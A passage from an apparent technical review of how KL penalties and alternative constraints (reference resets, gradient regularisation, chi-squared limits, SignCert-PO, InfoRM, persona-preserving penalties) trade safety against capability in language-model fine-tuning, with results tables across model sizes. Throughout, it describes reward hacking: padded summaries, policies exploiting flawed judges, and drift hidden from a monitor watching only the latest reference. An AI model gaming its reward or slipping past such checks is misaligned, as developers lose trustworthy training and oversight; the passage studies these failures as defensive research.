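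The original model scored at or near zero on both tasks, so its success rate can't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that the algebra exercise contradicts something the model predicts with high confidence, and the penalty is largest for answers to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. On the Faroese questions, the model may have assigned the right words a fairly high probability but failed to give them in exactly the required form.

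One small experiment did use reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on school mathematics, with three seeds per setting.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 90.7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| GRPO, β = 1.0 | 61.3% |

A penalty of 0.1 reduced a 24-point gain by 3 points, and a penalty of 0.3 reduced it by about half. The researchers didn't test the safety of these models, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped preserve earlier safety training.

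A KL term can be applied to different prompts from those used for the task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, again by SFT on fixed data. They applied the KL term to about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, leaving the model free to change on the task. Adding these examples to the training mix without the KL term did not preserve the model's alignment. Giving them more weight did, but worsened task performance. Applying the KL term to them was one of the two methods with the best trade-off between alignment and task performance, though some trade-off remained.

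This seems to conflict with the results of Kaczér and colleagues, who successfully mixed in a similar amount of data, about 270 examples. The quality of the examples probably explains some of the difference. Azarbal and colleagues also found that mixing in a more diverse set of safety examples worked better.

Their second experiment shows how narrow the protection can be. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the user's proposed answers were always correct. The model improved at mathematics but also started to agree with wrong answers, including ones about medicine and capital cities. A KL term on examples that corrected mistakes about capital cities looked promising, though results varied widely over six seeds. Only correction examples about common divisors prevented false agreement on that topic. Developers who use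 a KL term this way therefore need examples fairly close to every behaviour they want to preserve.

### Loss of ability in small and large models

The best-known result on how the alignment tax changes with model size comes from Bai and colleagues' 2022 study. Preference training made their small models worse at many standard language tests. It improved the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt had no worked examples, and left their scores about the same when the prompt included some.

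The runs behind this result had almost no KL penalty, so they provide almost no evidence about how much performance is lost to regularisation. People often cite the result as evidence that alignment reduces performance less in larger models.

Another early result shows why the two costs need separate measurements. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences. Preference training lowered its scores on several public tests. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning updates reversed most of the drop with little effect on the preference reward. Raising the KL coefficient reduced the reward substantially and still did not restore the scores on two reading tests. On those models, a stronger KL penalty had a high regularisation cost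 and was a poor way to lower the alignment tax. The pretraining text acts directly on the abilities at risk, much as Azarbal and colleagues' KL term acts on examples of the behaviour they want to keep.

Newer experiments suggest that the tax still tends to fall with size, but less consistently. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave safety training to five reasoning models. In their method, OPSA, the model being trained (the student) answers a prompt, and a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher. The teacher also receives an instruction that makes it more likely to refuse if the prompt is harmful, or one that encourages a helpful answer if the prompt is harmless. Training reduces the KL divergence between teacher and student at each token of the student's answer.

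OPSA was compared with SFT on fixed answers that the model had written earlier under a refusal instruction. The safety score in the table combines harmful answers with needless refusals, and the reasoning score is the average of three mathematics and science tests and two programming tests.

| Model | Safety score before and after OPSA | Reasoning change, SFT | Reasoning change, OPSA | OPSA, without programming |
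|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 → 88.2 | −7.4 | −3.7 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 → 92.9 | −3.6 | +0.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 → 96.4 | −0.7 | +2.5 | −1.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 → 78.1 | −3.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 → 93.1 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

With SFT, the loss shrank with size in both families. With OPSA, it shrank in the Qwen3 models, and the two larger ones appeared to improve because of their results on the programming tests. All three Qwen3 models got worse on mathematics and science, although the largest lost least. The R1-Distill models lost little at either size, and the larger one lost slightly more.

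The larger Qwen3 models also began with better safety scores, so they needed less correction. The smallest model gained 28 points of safety and the largest gained 13. Part of the apparent benefit of size could therefore come from doing less safety training. The R1-Distill models are a check on this because the larger one gained more safety than the smaller one, 26 points compared with 22, and lost slightly more reasoning ability.

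An average can also hide new problems. After OPSA, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 20.8% of harmless prompts on one test, up from none. The 8-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 0.5% to 11.3%.

Fu and colleagues think OPSA harms general abilities less than SFT because the decision to refuse usually depends on the first few words of an answer. In a test on the smallest model, the divergence between the teacher and the original model peaked in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Training on the student's own answers concentrates the correction on those early tokens, while SFT weights every token of a fixed answer equally.

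The method uses its KL term to change the model. It has no reward to maximise and no penalty for moving away from the student's starting behaviour on harmful prompts. The results therefore show that safety training can leave reasoning mostly intact, but they do not measure how much reward a model would lose by staying close to its reference during ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A geometric account of the alignment tax

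*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why the tax might fall with model size for some abilities and persist for others. The theory represents a model's internal state as a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is the width of the network. Moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and moving it in another improves a particular ability. The angle between the two directions is α.

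A limit on KL divergence limits how far training can move the point. Since the divergence grows with the square of a small change, four times the budget allows twice the distance. If the greatest distance is B, the largest safety gain available alongside a change of ΔC in ability is

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

If training must leave the ability unchanged (ΔC = 0), the largest safety gain is B sin α. The whole budget is available for safety when α is 90 degrees, 87% of it at 60 degrees, and half at 30 degrees.

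Young defines the *tax rate*, τ, as cos²α for a single ability, and extends it to several abilities at once. Squaring discards the sign, so τ is the same whether the safety and ability directions largely agree or largely oppose each other. If they agree, safety training improves the ability. A high tax rate therefore means that safety and the ability are hard to change separately, not necessarily that safety training harms the ability.

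The prediction about size comes from how a network stores many features in a limited number of dimensions. Some abilities overlap with safety because of what they involve. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. Others overlap only because the network has run out of room to keep them apart. If those chance overlaps are random, the tax rate is about

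$$\tau\approx\tau_0+\frac{m'}{d}$$

where τ₀ is the part due to real overlap and m′ is the number of abilities that overlap only by chance. With 100 such abilities, the second term is 0.10 in a network 1,000 dimensions wide and 0.01 in one 10,000 dimensions wide. The first term stays the same however large the network becomes. The second stops shrinking if the number of abilities to be preserved grows as fast as the width, which is possible when developers expect more of each new model.

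Young presents no experiments. The theory fits several earlier findings, including the success of methods that keep safety updates away from directions used by other abilities. Young doesn't count these findings as evidence, because many similar theories would fit them too. The theory's main assumption, that models represent concepts as directions, has experimental support for simple behaviours such as refusal. The scaling formula and the assumption of random overlap behind it remain untested.

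Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across a family of models and checking whether it shrinks or levels off. Fu and colleagues' scores for Qwen3 come closest to such a test. The loss on competition mathematics fell with model size, from 11.6 points to 3.9 and then 0.6. On graduate-level science questions, the smallest model gained 1.4 points, while the two larger ones lost 2.1 and 2.2. This resembles the predicted split between abilities, but three sizes are too few to establish it. The largest model also scored 97% on the mathematics test before training, which left little room for a large difference. Fu and colleagues didn't measure the directions the theory is about.

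The same geometry applies when training aims to improve an ability and must preserve safety, as in RLVR. The largest gain in ability that leaves safety unchanged is again B sin α. If the two directions are at right angles, learning the task does not harm safety, so the alignment tax is zero. A KL limit still caps the gain in ability at B, but it no longer protects safety, so any further gain the model could have made by moving further counts as regularisation cost. If Young is right that chance overlaps shrink in wider networks, larger models could have a lower alignment tax and a higher regularisation cost at the same KL budget. Developers could then loosen the constraint, unless they also needed it to prevent reward hacking, which this geometry leaves out.

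## Other ways of constraining the policy, and whether they scale better

A KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, whether the change is a better proof, a new greeting or a reward hack. Several newer methods penalise only certain changes, or move the reference model during training. If one of them preserves more improvement at the same level of safety, developers can use it to avoid part of the loss from regularisation. Evidence on how these methods scale is limited, because the largest policy in any of the size comparisons has 6.9 billion parameters.

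### Moving the reference model

A *reference reset* replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, and training then continues with the same penalty. Liu and colleagues introduced resets for long reasoning runs in 2025, in a method called ProRL. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains that these resets were meant to stop the KL penalty from outweighing the reward late in a run.

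If every round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where π_ref is the original reference. A single run with a penalty of β/k would reach the same policy. Resets therefore permit improvements that the original penalty ruled out. The task that the original model solves once in a million attempts, which stopped at a 2% success rate with β = 0.1, would reach 99.8% after one reset and a further round.

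For the same reason, the penalty no longer limits total drift. The table below uses the example of the three summaries again, with β = 2 and a reset after each round.

| Round | KL from latest reference | KL from original model | Padded summaries | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 nats | 0.05 nats | 11% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.07 nats | 0.25 nats | 21% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.07 nats | 0.62 nats | 36% | 0.04 |
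| 4 | 0.07 nats | 1.11 nats | 52% | −0.17 |

A developer who watched only the divergence from the latest reference would see nothing unusual, even as the policy moved so far from the original model that half its summaries were hacks.

Resetting the reference model to the current policy weakens the protection against reward hacking because the reward model stays the same. Later rounds can move the policy towards text that the reward model scores inaccurately, unless developers also collect new comparisons. Resets put earlier safety training at even greater risk. If the policy refuses fewer dangerous requests by the end of a round, so does the next reference, and the penalty then discourages a return to the old behaviour. The effect on fluency and variety depends on when the reset happens. If the policy has already begun to repeat itself, the new reference will too.

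In experiments, resets did better than the formula predicts. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps reached about the same proxy reward by step 1,200 as a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. The formula roughly predicts this match in proxy reward, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering β in stages without moving the reference gave only part of the improvement.

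Resets helped small models most. They raised the win rate against the dataset's own summaries from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gained 8 points, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 82% with or without resets.

An older method uses resets to pull the policy back. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) keep a running average of the policy's weights. At each reset, they replace the policy's weights with this average and restart the average from the initial model. The reference model stays fixed, and the KL penalty is very weak between resets so that the policy can explore.

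One test of Elastic Reset used two translation models, French to English and English to German, trained together on French–German pairs alone. The intermediate English can drift because the training data contains no English to compare it with. The French-to-English BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, ended at 29.6 with no restraint, 30.8 with a KL penalty and 36.3 with Elastic Reset. For the full translation into German, Elastic Reset scored only 0.3 points lower than the KL penalty.

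How close a reset brings the policy to its initial weights depends on how quickly the average discounts older weights. The translation experiments used a decay rate of 0.99 per step, so the initial weights made up less than a millionth of the average after 1,400 steps, and resets came only every 23,000 steps. The recovered English may therefore come more from averaging recent weights than from returning to the initial ones, so the method may limit total drift less firmly than its design suggests.

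Noukhovitch and colleagues also improved slightly on a KL penalty when training a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, and they report better results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chatbot. The tasks differ too much for these experiments to show a trend with model size.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because of the shape of the reward around the policy. A flawed reward often has sharp peaks, where a trivial change such as odd formatting makes a wrong answer score highly. If true quality varies smoothly and two nearly identical answers get very different scores, the reward is wrong about at least one of them. In their runs with resets, the gradient grew at the start of each round and shrank after the reward levelled off, and the reward model's errors on the policy's own answers shrank with it.

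*Gradient regularisation* looks for flat regions directly. It maximises

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where J is the average proxy reward, φ stands for the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The program computes the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients tells it how to avoid steep regions. In one setup this raised the time for an update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds. The method needs no reference model, so a policy can move any distance.

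The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text doesn't satisfy. The paper also warns that if a reward has broad, flat regions that are wrong, the method would favour them. Nothing in the rule would preserve refusals or other earlier training.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the preference data and judged how often each model's answer beat a reference answer.

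| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

If the results with gradient regularisation roughly show what each model could have reached, the KL penalty reduced the improvement by 1.6 points at each of the two smaller sizes and by 6.4 points at 3 billion parameters. But the largest model could also have improved much more. The reduction was 28% of the possible improvement at the smallest size and 19% at the other two.

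Both trends are weak evidence, because much else changed with model size. Each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. The 3-billion-parameter reward model learned from 43,008 comparisons, and the others needed 86,016 to become accurate enough to use. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained for up to 1,000 steps and the others for up to 500. The researchers tried five values of β and three strengths of gradient regularisation at the smaller sizes, but only two values and one strength at 3 billion parameters.

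Chance also affects the results. When the researchers repeated the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters, the win rates with a KL penalty were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. Gradient regularisation beat the penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Resets beat both in the run with the most accurate reward model.

Their experiment on school mathematics allows a cleaner comparison, because both policies had the same reward. Either a program or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model checked the answers. The language model was given the correct solution, and the policy also earned points for formatting with either checker.

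| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program supplied the reward, the improvement with the penalty was 23% smaller than with gradient regularisation in the smaller model, but only 9% smaller in the larger one. With the judge, it was 44% smaller in the smaller model and 41% smaller in the larger one. The shortfall therefore shrank with model size when the reward was fairly reliable and hardly changed when the reward was easy to exploit. A penalty might remain necessary with the judge, because without one the larger policy's true accuracy collapsed, while the smaller one's still rose. These results come from two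 small models, with a single run at the larger size and an untuned β of 0.05.

### Charging more for rare answers

Another option is to keep the reference fixed but measure distance differently. The chi-squared divergence, χ², takes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's for each answer, averages the square of that ratio over answers sampled from the reference, and subtracts 1. Squaring makes the penalty for amplifying a rare outcome much larger. Raising an outcome's probability from p to q requires a χ² of at least (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)).

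| Change | Least KL | Least χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Success from 60% to 90% | 0.23 nats | 0.38 |
| Success from 30% to 90% | 0.79 nats | 1.7 |
| Success from 1% to 90% | 3.82 nats | 80 |
| Hacking from 5% to 10% | 0.02 nats | 0.05 |
| Hacking from 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 nats | 9.8 |
| Hacking from 1 in a million to 10% | 1.06 nats | 10,000 |

Suppose developers set the limit just high enough for a model to go from 60% to 90%. A hack with a starting probability of 0.1% could then grow to 7% of answers under the KL limit, but only 2% under the χ² limit. The χ² limit has a smaller advantage for a hack that already makes up 5% of answers, which could reach 25% under KL and 18% under χ².

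*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a reason to use χ² when the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the starting policy. Put both rewards on a scale where their standard deviation under that policy is 1. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). No policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the gain in proxy reward, and the rest must be real:

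$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

For example, if r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A KL limit gives no such guarantee if the errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, the KL divergence shrinks as the policy shifts toward rarer errors, but χ² rises from about 10 to 1,000, so a χ² limit would rule those policies out.

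*Correlated Proxies* applies the divergence to the states a policy visits and the actions it takes there. An agent that works in many steps can then choose actions in a new way, as long as it reaches similar situations in similar proportions. This helps less in ordinary text generation, where the state is usually everything written so far, so any change in wording produces a different state.

The inequality does not include model size, but the table suggests how the required divergence would change with scale. Going from a 1% to a 60% starting success rate cuts the KL needed for 90% success by a factor of 17 and the χ² by a factor of more than 200. Compared with a KL limit, a χ² limit would therefore favour strong models more on familiar tasks and restrict them more on tasks they can barely do. The correlation r may also fall as policies improve, because reward models rank answers less accurately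 when all of them are good. Developers would then need a lower χ² limit for the same guarantee.

### Discounting rewards that could easily be wrong

A method called SignCert-PO, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, acts on individual answers. Working within a variant of GRPO, it calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to put an answer on the other side of its group's average reward, which would reverse the direction of the update. For answer j, this is

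$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

where A_j is the reward minus the group's average, h_j is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and h̄ is the average representation. The program then multiplies the answer's effect on the update by 1 − ε/Δ_j.

Two answers might both score 1 point above average, one at a distance of 2 from the average representation and the other at 10. Their values of Δ are then 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first gets a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of −1, so the policy becomes less likely to write the second. Plain KL would penalize both according to their probability under the reference model, regardless of how reliable their scores were.

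The results below are win rates against reference answers for the same reinforcement-learning algorithm with and without this weighting. Both versions use a KL penalty.

| Policy | Task | KL penalty alone | With SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 66.9% | 66.0% |
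| Qwen2.5 3B | Summaries | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The paper notes that the advantage narrows as the policy and its reward model grow, and suggests that smaller reward models become inaccurate sooner. The gold evaluator for the summaries also changed with model size, but this doesn't explain the narrowing in the Pythia models. The gap was even wider, at 50 points, when GPT-4.1 Nano, which evaluated the two larger policies, judged the 1-billion-parameter policy.

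Better reward models may not be the whole explanation either. To save memory, the researchers trained the 6.9-billion-parameter policy against a 1-billion-parameter reward model, and the policy reached 87.3% with the KL penalty alone. The 1-billion-parameter policy did far worse with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. This is the opposite of the mathematics experiment, where the larger policy collapsed against the same judge. In the Pythia comparison, the researchers also changed the evaluator that labelled the preference data, and they ran the largest policy only once.

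The 39-point gap at 1 billion parameters arose mostly because the policy trained with the KL penalty alone declined after its peak. It reached an average peak of 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Good early stopping would therefore have closed most of the gap. SignCert-PO can't replace the KL penalty, since gold reward collapsed with either method at β = 0.001.

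### Measuring distance inside the reward model or under another prompt

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the reward model's internal representation to measure how far answers have moved from the starting model's. Their reward model, InfoRM, is trained to compress each answer into a set of numbers that keeps information that predicts human preferences and discards the rest. In this compressed space, reward-hacked answers lay far from the starting model's answers, while ordinary ones stayed close. The researchers observed this pattern in four language models and 15 datasets, which is evidence that it is general but doesn't show how it changes with model size.

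Their penalty grows with an answer's *Mahalanobis distance* from the starting model's answers, which divides the shift along each direction by how much those answers usually vary along it. A shift of one unit counts as 0.5 along a direction where answers typically vary by two units, and as 10 where they vary by 0.1. If InfoRM treats a fixed opening phrase as irrelevant to preferences, the phrase could therefore add nothing to the penalty, however much it increases the KL.

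The same compression could hide a harmful change that the preference data never covered, such as compliance with an unusual dangerous request. A strong policy could also write unusually good answers that look like outliers, and the penalty would discourage that improvement. This problem could get worse with scale, because a better policy is more likely to write answers unlike any from the starting model.

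Zhao and colleagues instead choose where the KL penalty applies. They argue that the persona a model adopts without a system prompt, its default persona, also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a behaviour stayed more confined to its training prompt when that prompt's persona was further from the default. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

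Their *persona-preserving* penalty therefore compares the policy with the original model only when there is no system prompt. The task has a system prompt, so the policy can change freely when that prompt is present. This report earlier used the method as the baseline for measuring how much an ordinary KL penalty lowers performance on coding problems. Without a system prompt, the model trained with the persona-preserving penalty reached 45.1% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for the model trained with the ordinary penalty, and neither hacked.

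Hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, where the penalty didn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging the hack under other prompts made the policy less likely to find it during training. When they instead used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-4B to hack, a similar penalty cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the rate under the training prompt was 74.2%. The protection may therefore fail for a more capable model that can already perform the hack, because it would do so early in training and be rewarded for it. The reinforcement-learning test used only one model size, so it can't show whether this happens.

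### Whether the savings grow with size

If a KL penalty wasted more improvement in larger models, a better constraint's lead over it should grow with model size. For resets, gradient regularisation and SignCert-PO, that lead shrank between the smallest and largest policy in seven of nine cases, counting each method, task and model family separately. One exception was SignCert-PO on Qwen2.5 summaries, where the lead grew by about 2 points, which could easily be chance. The other was gradient regularisation on the instruction task, where the reward model, the training length and the search for settings changed along with policy size.

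The lead also shrinks when measured in odds, so win rates approaching 100% don't fully explain it. SignCert-PO multiplied the odds of winning by 5.6 for the smallest Pythia model, 1.5 for the middle one and 1.2 for the largest. But most of these experiments improved the reward along with the policy, and none compared the methods at an equal, separately measured level of safety. They show large gains from the alternatives in small models with poor rewards, and give little reason to expect larger ones in larger models.

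These methods are more likely to change how the penalty for distance from the original model grows with the length of training and of answers. Resets stop that penalty from growing throughout a long run, but they let the policy drift away from the original model. Gradient regularisation doesn't penalise distance at all. InfoRM bases its penalty on one distance for the whole answer instead of adding up a divergence at every token, so a long chain of reasoning need not be penalised more than a short reply. The persona-preserving penalty depends on answers to prompts without the task's system prompt, so the length of the task's own answers doesn't directly affect it. Testing these advantages would require runs of several lengths at each model size, including tasks with answers of thousands of tokens. The summarisation experiments with SignCert-PO limited answers to about 60 tokens.
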